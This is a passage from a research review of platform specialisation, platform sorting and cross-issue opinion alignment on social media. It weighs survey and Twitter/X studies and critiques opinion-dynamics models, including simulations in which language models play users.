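But "ever use" includes people who open an app once a year. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, report a separate survey of 5,123 adults, in which 52% visited Facebook daily, 48% YouTube, 24% TikTok and 10% X. The daily audiences of Facebook and YouTube could be almost the same people or have nobody in common, because these totals don't measure overlap.

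People get news on fewer platforms than they use. HispanicAd's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* reproduces a Pew survey from August 2025, in which 38% of US adults regularly got news on Facebook, 35% on YouTube, 20% each on Instagram and TikTok, and 12% on X. The shares for these and seven smaller platforms add up to 154%, or about 1.5 platforms per adult. At least a fifth of adults therefore regularly get news on at most one of these platforms, so they cannot regularly follow different issues on different ones.

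Six networks each reached more than 10% of people with news every week in the 2025 international survey by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Only two did a decade earlier.

### Where people meet politics

X has the clearest reputation as a political platform. *News and politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram* summarises a Pew survey of 10,287 adult internet users in March 2024, in which 59% of X users gave keeping up with politics as a reason for using it. A much smaller share of users on each of the other three platforms gave that reason.

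People also see politics without looking for it. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram* (2024) found that 36% of Instagram users and roughly half of Facebook users see at least some political content there. A platform can therefore influence many people's political opinions even if few of them use it for politics.

In 2023 the Reuters Institute asked people which news topics they pay attention to on each network. Twitter users were more likely than others to follow politics and business, while users of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook were slightly more likely to look at funny posts about the news. The war in Ukraine got less attention than national politics or business news on every network, so platforms don't differ on every issue.

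A platform's specialisation also depends on the country. The same survey found that people use TikTok for political news much more in Peru, Kenya and Brazil than in the United States, Canada or Singapore. *Comparing User Activity on X and Mastodon* (2025) compares posts, mainly Japanese, on X and on two servers of Mastodon, a network of independently run communities. The most common topics on X included mobile games, swapping goods and promotions by convenience stores, while society and politics was among the three most common topics on one of the Mastodon servers.

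Most posts can be apolitical even on platforms that people associate with politics. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* classifies 87.3% of the posts it examined as apolitical. Social policy accounted for only 0.4% of all posts, or about 196,000.

### One subject, several versions

Content studies can detect finer differences than surveys. *#MakeBeefGreatAgain* (2026) follows early online discussion of "Make America Healthy Again", a US health movement, on six social media platforms and in web articles. TikTok posts mostly expressed patriotic and partisan support. Web articles, X, YouTube and Facebook leaned towards health policy and the election campaign, while Instagram and Reddit leaned towards healthy living and health policy.

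The study measures these differences with Cramér's V, which is 0 if every platform has the same mix of topics and 1 if each platform has only one topic. The value was 0.49. With two equally large platforms and two equally common topics, this would mean each topic makes up about 75% of the posts on one platform and 25% on the other. That is close to the 70–30 split in the four-person illustration, where alignment fell from 1 to 0.32 in three steps.

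All these platforms hosted the same movement, though, and the study compares aspects of it. A model that treats the whole movement as one issue would miss the differences the study found, while a model that treats health policy and partisan support as separate issues would need quite different shares for them. Platforms probably look more specialised the more narrowly a modeller defines the issues.

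The comparison also depends on which users are studied. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) compares conservative discussion on Reddit with that on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. The communities matched most closely on topics where conservatives largely agree, such as gun policy, abortion and taxes. Truth Social had a disproportionately high share of posts about media appearances and events.

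But two groups of users on Truth Social also differed from each other, by more than five percentage points on 15 of 37 topics. The group that represents the wider culture of Trump's movement gave seven points more attention to censorship by technology companies. Some apparent differences between platforms could therefore come from which users a researcher samples.

### The same people on different platforms

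Following the same people on several platforms would help to separate the effect of the platform from the effect of its users. Qi, Dave and Ling (2025), in *Adapting Public Personas*, did something close to this for the 540 members of the US Congress, using posts from June to November 2024 and the policy statements on their official websites:

| | Members | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Official websites | 288 | 6,038 |
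| Facebook | 515 | 82,432 |
| X | 533 | 115,192 |
| TikTok | 77 | 2,886 |

Language models sorted each text into one of 11 categories, such as the economy or immigration, and scored its stance from −3 (left) to 3 (right). Election posts were most common on TikTok, while members used Facebook and X mainly to tell voters about their services. Republicans expressed stronger opinions than Democrats on Facebook and X, but weaker ones on TikTok and members' websites.

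This looks like the same people raising different issues on different platforms, but the TikTok results come from a small and unusual group. Of the 77 members on TikTok, 64 were Democrats, and four of those Democrats wrote about 35% of all the posts there. Three of the four were running for the Senate that autumn, which could explain much of the focus on the election. Facebook and X are easier to compare, because at least 508 members posted on both. The economy, health care and foreign policy were the leading policy issues on those two platforms and on the websites.

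The models' labels are also imprecise, with topic labels matching human ones for 64% to 79% of texts, depending on the platform, and stance labels matching for only 53% of website statements. Politicians have staff who plan what to post where, so ordinary users may behave differently. No study seems to have tracked which issues a large sample of ordinary users raises on each platform.

Issues can also separate people within a single platform. In an early example from 2019, researchers built a multiplex network from the tweets of 490 Danish politicians in the month before the 2015 parliamentary election. They selected 23 hashtags, grouped them into 12 themes, such as refugees, climate and the economy, and gave each theme its own layer. They linked two politicians in a layer if both had used the same hashtag on that theme.

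An algorithm that looked for communities of closely linked politicians found three in this network and eight in one whose layers were follows, retweets and replies. When the researchers analysed each week separately, the communities changed considerably. In the second week, every community included both left-wing and right-wing parties. By the last week, one community contained only right-wing parties and focused on refugees and government interference, while another contained only left-wing parties and focused on the economy. Two mixed communities remained, both with an interest in climate.

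Specialisation by issue and by politics therefore went together here, although everyone was on Twitter. But two politicians were linked if each had used the same hashtag even once, whether or not they had read each other's tweets. This makes the network better evidence of which issues each party raised than of who influenced whom.

### Platforms that lean to one side

Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem*, introduced the term "echo platform" for an entire platform whose users are like-minded and rarely meet opposing views. They collected 117 million links that nearly six million users had posted on nine platforms, mostly in posts about the 2020 US presidential election. Four platforms were mainstream, and five were "alt-tech" platforms, which earlier reports had described as regularly hosting far-right or extremist content.

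The team estimated users' politics from the news sites they linked to, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, which range from extreme left to extreme right. They converted the ratings to scores from −1 to 1 and averaged the scores across each user's links to rated sites, leaving out users with fewer than ten such links. If Ana shared six links to left-centre sites, which score −0.33, and four to centre sites, which score 0, her leaning would be about −0.2.

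The variance of these leanings shows how politically diverse a platform's users were. The table also gives the share of links to sites that the rating service considers questionable, for example because they promote conspiracy theories:

| Platform | Variance of users' leanings | Links to questionable sites |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.19 | 14% |
| BitChute (alt-tech) | 0.17 | 22% |
| Facebook | 0.16 | 15% |
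| Twitter | 0.16 | 16% |
| Voat (alt-tech) | 0.10 | 42% |
| Gab (alt-tech) | 0.06 | 65% |
| Parler (alt-tech) | 0.06 | 63% |
| Reddit | 0.04 | 3% |
| Scored (alt-tech) | 0.04 | 78% |

Facebook and Twitter each had one camp on the left and one on the right. Almost all users of Gab, Parler and Scored were on the right, and almost all Reddit users were on the left.

However, the Reddit links all came from one forum, r/Politics. Reddit also hosts the conservative discussion that *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* examines, so the low variance applies to one community within Reddit, not the whole platform. BitChute's high variance is also doubtful, because few of its users had shared ten rated links.

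Links connected the platforms. Twitter received more links from every other platform than expected from the total number of links that each platform sent and received. People can therefore encounter material from a platform whose users they never meet. But not all links show approval. Six forums, most of them far-right or devoted to conspiracy theories, posted 89.5% of Voat's links to left-leaning sites. Di Martino and colleagues suspect that the forums' users were mocking the articles.

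### Twitter between two elections

In 2026, Di Martino and colleagues published a successor study of platform sorting, the movement of users to platforms where most others share their politics. They compared Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and Twitter in the 2020 and 2024 election years, and added Bluesky and Truth Social for 2024.

Twitter changed the most. The share of its rated links that went to left-leaning sites fell from 16% to 10%, and the share to left-centre sites fell from 48% to 34%. The share to questionable sites rose from 18% to 30%. In 2024, Bluesky's users were strongly left-leaning, and Truth Social's were mostly on the extreme right.

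The team also measured users' attention on each platform as the fraction of all likes, comments and similar reactions that went to each of 79 leading news sites. They compared platforms using the cosine similarity of these fractions, which is 1 if the fractions are identical and 0 if the platforms have no site in common. If there were only two sites, and users on one platform split their attention 80–20 between them while users on another split it 20–80, the similarity would be 0.47.

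| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| YouTube in 2020 and 2024 | 0.80 |
| Reddit in 2020 and 2024 | 0.72 |
| Facebook in 2020 and 2024 | 0.66 |
| Twitter in 2020 and Bluesky in 2024 | 0.61 |
| Twitter in 2020 and 2024 | 0.48 |

By this measure, Bluesky in 2024 resembled the old Twitter more than the new Twitter did. The team also found that the combined users of Twitter and Bluesky in 2024 had a similar distribution of leanings to Twitter's users in 2020, as we would expect if many left-leaning users had moved to Bluesky.

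Another possible explanation is that the people who stayed on Twitter changed their minds. To test this, the team followed 6,786 users who had posted at least ten times in both election years. Of those who leaned left in 2020, 96.2% still did in 2024, as did 87.4% of those who leaned right. The team then simulated how often users would change sides if their leaning varied randomly by as much as their own links did. In the simulation, 90.9% of left-leaning users and 88.1% of right-leaning users stayed on the same side. Right-leaning users therefore changed sides about as often as chance would suggest, and left-leaning users did so less often.

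This makes conversion an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show where anyone went, because neither study traced users from one platform to another. The 6,786 users are only about 0.2% of the 3.6 million who shared a rated link on Twitter in 2020. The two Twitter samples came from different collections, with 69.6 million rated links in 2020 and 1.5 million in 2024, so sampling differences may have contributed to the change.

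Surveys confirm that X's audience changed, but by their measure it is far from one-sided. Gottfried and Park give the figures for 2023 and 2025, and the 2026 figures come from Pew's latest survey:

| | Republicans who use X | Democrats who use X |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20% | 26% |
| 2025 | 24% | 19% |
| 2026 | 20% | 19% |

If the two parties are about equally large, Republicans made up 43% of X's partisan users in 2023, 56% in 2025 and 51% in 2026, which is close to an even split. The Reuters Institute's 2025 report describes right-leaning people moving to X after Elon Musk bought it, while some progressives left or used it less.

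Surveys count everyone who ever opens the app, whereas the link studies count only people who post links to rated news sites. Both are useful, because the people who post links may be a small minority but supply much of what others read. The link studies also leave out posts without links, TikTok and Instagram. Because they select posts about elections, they can show which side a platform's users are on, but not whether taxes or migration gets more attention there.

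The most one-sided platforms are small. In 2025, 4% of US adults used Bluesky and 3% used Truth Social, while 71% used Facebook. Most Americans who use social media are therefore on at least one large platform with users from both sides, although they may not see much of what the other side posts.

### Choosing issue shares

A modeller can't copy issue shares directly from these sources. An issue share describes how the influence on one issue divides among platforms, but surveys and content studies mostly show how one platform's posts divide among issues. Converting one into the other requires the size of each platform's audience. For example, a platform with a million posts, 2% of them about migration, has more posts about migration than a platform with 100,000 posts, 10% of them on that issue.

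The August 2025 news survey allows a rough estimate of each platform's influence on an issue. If the issue takes up the same proportion of the news on the five largest platforms, and influence is proportional to the number of people who regularly get news there, Facebook has about 30% of the influence, YouTube 28%, Instagram and TikTok 16% each, and X 10%. If people saw twice as much of the issue on X as on the other platforms, X's share would rise to only about 18%. A small platform therefore has to be very specialised to have most of the influence on an issue.

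The number of posts may also be a poor measure of influence. Di Martino and colleagues (2026) found that links to questionable sites made up 17% of rated links on Facebook in 2024 but received 35% of the reactions. On Bluesky, they made up 3% of links and received 1% of reactions. Weighting posts by reactions would probably make a model better reflect what people see, although a reaction doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

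Average shares also hide large differences between people. Suppose Ana divides her time equally between Facebook and X, and Ben uses only Facebook. If migration takes up twice as much of what people see on X as on Facebook, then two thirds of the influence on Ana's view of migration comes through X, while Ben gets none of his through X. For an issue that both platforms cover equally, X's share would be half for Ana and still zero for Ben. A realistic model would therefore give each agent its own set of platforms and calculate the shares within that set.

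For broad issues such as the economy and health care, equal shares are a reasonable first assumption, because members of Congress gave them similar prominence on Facebook and X. For narrower topics, the modeller could try splits of up to about 75–25, in line with the study of the health movement. Platform sorting belongs in the links between agents rather than the issue shares, because users of a mostly left-wing platform can discuss taxes and migration in the same proportions as users of any other. Shares might also need to change during a run, as the Danish parties' themes did within a month.

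## Do the same people take matching sides on different issues online?

Issue alignment is the extent to which people's side on one issue, such as migration, predicts their side on another, such as vaccines. It concerns individuals, whereas issue shares and platform leanings describe whole platforms. In the models described earlier, alignment can come from overlapping arguments, a wish for coherence or equal issue shares. Researchers have mostly measured it on real platforms by looking at whom people retweet.

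### Finding camps on German Twitter

Pournaki, Gaisbauer and Olbrich (2025), in *How Influencers and Multipliers Drive Polarization and Issue Alignment on Twitter/X*, analysed 19 million German-language tweets. Between March 2021 and July 2023, they recorded the five most persistent trending topics of each day and collected tweets on each for 48 hours. They then sorted the trends into 25 issues, from Covid and migration to sport and gaming, using software that groups texts by meaning and some sorting by hand.

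The researchers then drew a network for each trend with at least 50 users, linking people who had retweeted each other. They treated a retweet as an endorsement, so they assumed that a dense group of users who retweeted each other shared an opinion. They used a statistical model to determine whether one group or two described each network better, and checked the results by eye. Two groups fitted better in 81% of the trends about right-wing extremism, 70% of those about Covid and 60% of those about migration, but in only 36% of those about sport and 11% of those about gaming.

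The next step compares pairs of users across all the trends in which both took part:

α(i,j) = (trends in the same camp − trends in opposite camps) / (trends in common)

If Ana and Ben have ten trends in common and were in the same camp in eight of them, α is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The researchers calculated α for the 1,000 users whom others retweeted most and the 1,000 who did the most retweeting. These users formed two clusters, one leaning left and the other right. Any user can then receive a score μ on each issue, from −1 (always with the left cluster) to 1 (always with the right). The alignment of two issues is the average product of the scores:

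τ(T₁,T₂) = (1/n) Σ_i μ_i(T₁) μ_i(T₂)

Someone who scores 0.9 on Covid and 0.8 on climate change adds 0.72 to the sum, while someone who scores 0.9 and −0.8 subtracts 0.72. If everyone were in the same camp on both issues, τ would be 1.

Pournaki and colleagues describe the alignment as very high for all issues except music and gaming. Covid, the role of journalism and German politics were among the most closely aligned issues. Social policy, a traditional dispute between left and right, was less closely aligned. The researchers therefore suspect that the camps reflect a newer divide, between sympathisers of the right-wing populist party AfD and people with liberal, universalist views.

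### Influencers and multipliers

The study calls the 1,000 most retweeted users "influencers" and the 1,000 most active retweeters "multipliers". Only 19 accounts were in both groups. Many influencers were politicians, journalists or media outlets, while most multipliers were not public figures. Multipliers took part in more trends than influencers, and their opinions were more aligned. Few multipliers looked automated. X had suspended about 6% of them by late 2024, and four had posting rhythms typical of bots.

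Pournaki and colleagues argue that influencers and multipliers drive alignment. Influencers write the content, and multipliers pick out what fits their politics and pass it on as a consistent set. This is plausible, but part of the difference between the groups could come from the method. A multiplier's camp depends mostly on whom they choose to retweet, while an influencer's camp also depends on who retweets them. For example, right-leaning users often retweeted left-leaning newspapers' reports on migration, which put some of these papers in the right-leaning camp on that issue.

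Alignment was also strong among the 13,440 "regular users", defined as those who took part in at least ten of the 25 issues. They made up about 2% of the 700,025 people in the data. Most of the others appeared in too few trends for their alignment to be measured.

### Surveys find much less alignment

By contrast, surveys of the general public find weak to moderate correlations between people's views on different issues. *Unfolding GAL-TAN* (Kurella and Rapp, 2025) used the European Values Study, which asked over 70,000 people in 12 Western European countries about their views between 1990 and 2017. It grouped 15 questions into five areas: the economy, moral questions such as abortion, gender roles, nationalism and the environment. In the group of countries that includes Germany, the correlation was 0.05 between views on the economy and the environment, and 0.27 between nationalism and the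 environment. The highest correlation was 0.43, between moral questions and gender roles. Political parties' positions were far more aligned, with most correlations between 0.5 and 1.

In this respect, the German Twitter users look more like parties than voters. One reason may be that the most active users are unusual. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2024), in *Anatomy of Elite and Mass Polarization in Social Networks*, tested this with Finnish tweets from the 12 weeks before the elections of 2019 and 2023. They found two camps on each of five issues: climate, immigration, social security, the economy and education. They divided each camp into a tightly connected core (the elite) and the users around it (the masses).

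They measured alignment by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if knowing people's camp on one issue doesn't help predict their camp on another, and 1 if it predicts it perfectly. This is not directly comparable with a survey correlation, so the table converts both into the share of people who take matching sides on two issues, where 50% is the share expected by chance. The conversion assumes two camps of equal size on Twitter. For the surveys, it assumes that opinions follow a bell curve and divides people at the average.

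| Group | Alignment, as measured | Matching sides, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents, Nordic countries, 1990–2017 | Correlation of 0.21 | 57% |
| Finnish Twitter, masses, 2019 | Mutual information of 0.13 | 71% |
| Finnish Twitter, masses, 2023 | Mutual information of 0.44 | 87% |
| Finnish Twitter, elites, 2023 | Above 0.8 for eight of ten issue pairs | 97% or more |

The figures for the first three groups are averages over all ten pairs of issues. Very active users therefore explain only part of the gap. Even in 2019, the Finnish masses were more aligned than survey respondents, although they too had chosen to retweet about politics. The Finnish estimates probably understate alignment because they exclude tweets that mentioned two issues at once.

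Timing may explain some of the rest. The survey data end in 2017, while alignment among the Finnish masses more than tripled over four years that included a pandemic and a war. But the same people may not have been on Twitter at the start and end of that period, so the rise doesn't show that anyone's opinions changed.

### What a retweet leaves out

Inferring opinions from retweets probably widens the gap too. Suppose Ana agrees with the accounts she follows on everything except migration. In a survey, she would report that disagreement. On Twitter, she might simply not retweet their posts about migration. The measure would then not place her in a camp on that issue, and she would have no effect on its measured alignment with other issues. If she did retweet those posts, perhaps out of loyalty, she would look fully aligned.

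Trending topics may add to this effect. Pournaki and colleagues point out that the same person could react differently to a survey question about the benefits of migration and an inflammatory post about a crime by an immigrant. They expect inflammatory posts to be common among trends because such posts attract attention. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), a follow-up on the German data, reports that hostile language is common there.

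Measured alignment also depends on the formula. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* uses normalised mutual information and reports little alignment between ten topics. In that study, 82% of users discussing the Trump administration opposed it, 17% were neutral and 1% supported it, and the figures for Elon Musk were almost the same. If stances on the two topics were completely unrelated, mutual information would be 0. But scoring opponents as −1, neutral users as 0 and supporters as 1, then averaging the product of each user's two scores, as in the German formula, would give about 0.64, because nearly everyone with a view is on the same side.

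This problem is smaller in the German data, which contain two substantial camps. Pournaki and colleagues also got similar results with two other measures, including mutual information adjusted for chance. Still, because of this problem, high alignment in Germany and low alignment on Bluesky don't show that the two populations think differently.

Measured alignment also depends on how researchers assign people to camps. On Bluesky, it was lower when a language model classified users' stances from their posts than when researchers grouped users by the repost network. The model often labelled plain headlines as neutral, which could hide some real alignment.

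A better test would compare the survey answers and posts of the same people. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021) uses a design that allows this. Respondents to a regular US survey about the pandemic and politics, with about 20,000 people in each wave, could volunteer their Twitter names. Applied to several issues, the same design could show whether people's positions look more aligned across issues on Twitter than in their survey answers.

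### From vaccines to the war in Ukraine

Loru, Galeazzi and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology and polarization set the agenda on social media*, studied three English-language debates on Twitter: COVID-19 vaccines (January 2020 to April 2021), the COP26 climate summit (June to November 2021) and the war in Ukraine (February 2022 to February 2023). For each debate, they counted how often each user retweeted each of the 300 most retweeted influential accounts. They then scored users from −1 to 1, so that people who retweeted similar accounts had similar scores.

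Most users were near one end or the other in all three debates. The larger group supported vaccination, climate action and aid for Ukraine, and the smaller one mostly opposed them. Between 89% and 99% of users in the majority in one debate were also in the majority in another. About 90% of users in the minority on vaccines were also in the minority on climate, and about as many were in the minority on Ukraine. The minorities on climate and Ukraine were less consistent, with 50% to 69% on the minority side in each of the other debates.

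The high figures for the majority are weaker evidence of alignment than they look. Of the climate majority, 99% were also in the vaccine majority, but together with the figure for the vaccine minority, this implies that roughly nine in ten of all users active in both debates were in the vaccine majority. The results for the vaccine minority are stronger evidence, because about 90% of that group were also in the climate minority, compared with only about one in eight of all users active in both debates.

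The vaccine data end ten months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so people's side on vaccines predicted their side in a debate that had not yet begun. Vaccines and military aid have few arguments in common, but Loru and colleagues suggest that a wider distrust of institutions connects the vaccine minority's views, much as a third issue can align two unrelated ones in the model by Baumann and colleagues. Still, some users in the minority on Ukraine supported climate action.

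These results apply only to people who retweeted prominent accounts in more than one debate. For vaccines and Ukraine, that was 91,647 people, out of about 8 million in the vaccine data and 7 million in the Ukraine data. Like the German and Finnish studies, this one leaves out people who have opinions but rarely retweet.

### Four dimensions in France

All three retweet studies describe two camps, but the German and Finnish methods could find only one or two groups per network. Peralta, Ramaciotti and colleagues (2023), in *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks*, used a method that could find a more complicated pattern. They studied 813 members of the French parliament and 230,254 Twitter users who each followed at least three of those members.

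They first placed users and politicians in an abstract space, so that people who followed similar politicians were close together. To give the space a meaning, they compared the average position of each party's politicians with ratings of the parties by political experts. This gave each user a position on four scales: left to right, nationalism, support for the European Union and hostility to elites. The correlations between the users' positions were:

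| | Nationalism | Support for the EU | Hostility to elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.61 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Nationalism | | −0.57 | 0.52 |
| Support for the EU | | | −0.73 |

Users' position on the left–right scale barely predicts their attitude to elites, but the four scales are far from independent. The correlations imply that a single line through the data would capture about 56% of the variation in users' positions, and a plane about 91%. French Twitter users were therefore quite aligned, but along two main directions instead of one. Sorting them into two camps would hide, for example, that the liberal right and the nationalists overlap on the left–right scale but differ on nationalism and elites.

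The positions depend on which politicians people follow, not on what they say about each issue. If Ana follows mostly politicians from one party, she is assigned roughly that party's positions on all four scales, even if she rejects its European policy. This may be why the correlations for users are so similar to those for politicians. Peralta and colleagues checked the positions against users' profiles and found, for instance, that people who called themselves right-wing were mostly placed on the right. That supports the individual scales but doesn't show that the correlations between them are accurate.

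Peralta and colleagues also fitted an opinion model to the data. In each interaction, a user either keeps their position or moves towards that of another user or a politician, by the same proportion on all four scales. A user who copies one politician therefore moves towards that politician's positions on every scale, which can create alignment without any coupling between issues. But they fitted the model to each scale separately, so its success doesn't show that alignment arises this way.

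### Following people across platforms

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Twitter, where the same people discuss every issue, so it can't show whether alignment would weaken if, say, migration and climate were discussed on different platforms. In the four-person illustration, separating the issues weakens alignment, but only because the two platforms connect different pairs of people.

Studies of one platform can also miss alignment. Suppose 100 people support both higher taxes and more migration, and another 100 oppose both. If the first group uses only one platform and the second only another, everyone on each platform agrees. A researcher who studied either platform alone would find no alignment, although the correlation between the two opinions across both platforms is 1. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* suggests that something like this may be happening as sorting makes platforms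 more politically uniform.

No study seems to have measured issue alignment among ordinary users across several platforms. Qi and colleagues' study of Congress comes closest, but it compares the two parties' average stances, so it doesn't show whether an individual member's views on two issues match more closely on one platform than on another.

Comparing platforms is difficult partly because methods based on retweets don't transfer easily to platforms that work differently. *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026) proposes scoring the text, so that the same procedure works on any text-based platform. This score measures how partisan a text is overall. To measure alignment, researchers would also need each user's stance on separate issues.

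## When is a single-issue model good enough, and can the richer models be tested?

Measuring people's stances on several issues across several platforms is difficult, so modellers need to know when one issue at a time will do. Suppose the aim is to predict how divided people will be on taxes. A model of taxes alone is enough if two conditions hold:

1. **No cross-issue coupling:** people's opinions on other issues don't change their opinion on taxes.
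2. **Independent contacts:** people's opinions on other issues don't affect whom they listen to about taxes.

If people discuss taxes on several platforms, the single network must also be a valid merger of them.

### What the conditions require

The first condition can hold for one issue and fail for another. In the fish and salmon example, suppose people's views of fish depended only on others' views of fish, while their views of salmon depended on others' views of both. A single-issue model would then be exact for fish but not for salmon.

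Even if both conditions hold for every issue, separate models can get issue alignment wrong. Suppose Ana copies Ben's opinions on taxes and migration whenever they meet. A voter model of each issue would give the right range of outcomes for that issue. But if the two models simulated meetings separately, they would miss the correlation created by copying both opinions at once.

The second condition is hard to check. Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, compared contacts on Reddit and Twitter with randomised networks that kept each user's number of contacts. The people a user replied to or followed varied less in opinion than in the randomised networks. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations in the two main reply networks and largest among followers. But each user had only one opinion score per dataset, so the study doesn't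 show whether views on migration affect whom people listen to about taxes. A direct test would take pairs of users who agree on taxes and check whether those who also agree on migration are in contact more often.

### Judging people on several issues at once

Bounded-confidence models show what happens when the second condition fails. Li, Luo and Chu (2025), in *Bounded-Confidence Models of Multi-Dimensional Opinions with Topic-Weighted Discordance*, let two agents influence each other on issue k only if this distance is below the confidence bound:

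d_k = ω × (gap on issue k) + (1 − ω) × (average gap on all issues)

At ω = 1 each issue is separate. With two issues and ω = 0.1, the issue under discussion counts for 55% of the distance between two people and the other issue for 45%. Suppose people influence each other only if their distance is within a bound of 0.2. Ana and Ben differ by 0.3 on taxes and agree on migration. When they discuss taxes their distance is 0.165, so they influence each other, though they would not if the issues were separate. Ana and Cara differ by 0.15 on taxes and 0.5 on migration. When they discuss taxes their distance is 0.31, so they don't influence each other, though they would if the issues were separate.

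The simulations used 2,000 agents, all linked to each other, and two kinds of starting opinions. In one population, opinions on the two issues were independent. In the other, an agent with opinion x on the first issue held 1 − |2x − 1| on the second, so moderates on the first issue scored highest on the second and both extremes scored lowest. In both populations, opinions on each issue taken alone were evenly spread between 0 and 1.

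| Starting opinions | Bound | Separate issues | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | Fragmentation | Consensus if ω is 0.4 or less |
| Dependent | 0.225 | Consensus in most runs | Two or three clusters in most runs if ω is small |

A single-issue model can predict too much disagreement or too little. When opinions on the two issues are independent, agreement on one helps people overcome a gap on the other. In one run with a bound of 0.1, the effective number of opinion clusters was about 15 with separate issues and 5 with ω = 0.1. In the dependent population, two people on the same side of the first issue who differ by 0.2 on it differ by 0.4 on the second. At ω = 0.1, their distance on the first issue is 0.29, which is too far for them to influence each other, although a single-issue model would let them. At most other bounds, ω made little difference in this population.

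The correlation between the issues is 0 in both populations, because the two halves of the dependent population cancel out. A researcher who measured only the spread on each issue and the correlation between them could not tell which result to expect.

Li and colleagues also divided the agents into two communities, with a tenth of the possible links between them. When the communities started on opposite sides of one issue, consensus required a larger bound than when the same opinions were scattered at random. If there was no consensus, every final cluster lay inside a single community.

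### When people care about different issues

In the model by Bartel and colleagues, people weigh the issues differently, so influence can be one-sided. For example, Ana may consider Ben close to her on the issues she cares about, while Ben considers her distant.

In one example with three issues and a scale from −1 to 1, 45% of people hold right-wing opinions of 0.75 on every issue and 45% hold left-wing opinions of −0.75. The other 10% are right-wing on the first issue, which matters most to them, and left-wing on the other two. A separate model of each issue would predict no change, since the camps are 1.5 apart and the bound is about 0.92. In the combined model, the mixed group considers the right-wing camp close enough to listen to and adopts its views on the other two issues, while the right-wing camp doesn't move towards the mixed group. The majority on those two issues switches from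 55% left-wing to 55% right-wing, and all three issues become perfectly aligned.

The example depends on the bound, which Bartel and colleagues set at 11/12, exactly the mixed group's distance from the right-wing camp on the second and third issues. With a smaller bound the three groups stayed apart, and with a much larger one everybody agreed.

The model assumes that people know each other's current opinions on every issue, but they may not on a platform where people discuss only taxes. Separate platforms could therefore make single-issue models more accurate. Li and colleagues suggest extending their model to several layers but haven't done so.

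### A simulation in which language models play the users

A modeller can also let a language model determine how issues affect each other. In *MTOS*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 users for 30 rounds on a single network. Qwen 2.5, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, played each user, who had an assigned age, gender, education and personality. Opinions ranged from −2 to 2.

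Agents chose partners in one of two ways. In the first, two neighbours could talk if their average opinions across all issues differed by at most 0.1. This test is crude because someone at 2 on one issue and −2 on another has the same average as someone neutral on both. In the second, the language model read both profiles and decided whether the two should talk.

The language model also recommended an issue for each agent, using the agent's profile and memory, the popularity of each issue and the agent's fatigue with it. Fatigue depends on s, the share of an agent's past conversations that were about the issue:

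fatigue = (e^(5s) − 1)/(e^5 − 1)

An agent's fatigue is 0.08 when half of its conversations have been about taxes and 0.36 when 80% have. After talking, agents updated their opinions using their memories, and strong opinions faded slightly over time.

The paper compares these runs with an earlier single-issue simulation. Its text doesn't give the number of issues in the multi-issue runs, which were unrelated to each other in this comparison. The table shows the change from start to finish, including runs without some of the mechanisms:

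| Run | Variance of opinions | Correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Single issue | −1.57 | +0.60 |
| Several issues, full model | −1.19 | +0.48 |
| Several issues, opinions don't fade | −1.49 | +0.56 |
| Several issues, no recommended issues | −1.99 | +0.16 |
| Several issues, none of the special mechanisms | −2.16 | +0.13 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that unrelated issues reduce polarisation and weaken echo chambers, in which people mostly hear views like their own. The claim about echo chambers fits the full model, where neighbours became less alike than in the single-issue run. The claim about polarisation is doubtful. The paper measures polarisation by variance, which fell less with several issues than with one, so if the runs started with the same spread of opinions, the run with several issues ended with more disagreement.

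Having several issues was also not enough to preserve disagreement. Without recommended issues, opinions converged more in the multi-issue run than in the single-issue run. The paper lists only one random seed, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Running both versions for the same 30 rounds is also a problem. Each conversation covers one issue, so opinions on each would converge more slowly in the multi-issue version even if the issues had no effect on each other. Running that version for longer would be fairer.

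The comparison between related and unrelated issues avoids part of this problem. Opinions converged quickly when a second issue strongly supported the same side as the main one, and stayed more diverse when it strongly opposed the main one. Weaker relationships had smaller effects in the same directions.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Agents played by language models may agree too easily. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) lists excessive agreement and avoidance of intense conflict among their known problems. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents with human-like profiles tended to reach factual consensus, probably because of the model's prior knowledge. The fall in variance in every MTOS run could be partly due to these tendencies rather than social influence.

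*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) also cites earlier studies which found that the opinions language models express differ from those of many American demographic groups, and that agents told to argue for one view drift towards the model's biases. In group deliberations analysed in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), agents from some model families even moved outside the range of their starting opinions, which cannot happen in opinion models based on averaging.

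Simulated opinions can also change in unrealistic ways. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), agents calibrated on real data tended to change their opinions abruptly, while opinions in a classical model changed gradually.

These findings don't rule out language models as a tool. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* also describes OpinioNet, a 2026 model whose language-model agents represent ideological communities. OpinioNet predicted real social media trajectories better than three classical models, including both standard bounded-confidence models.

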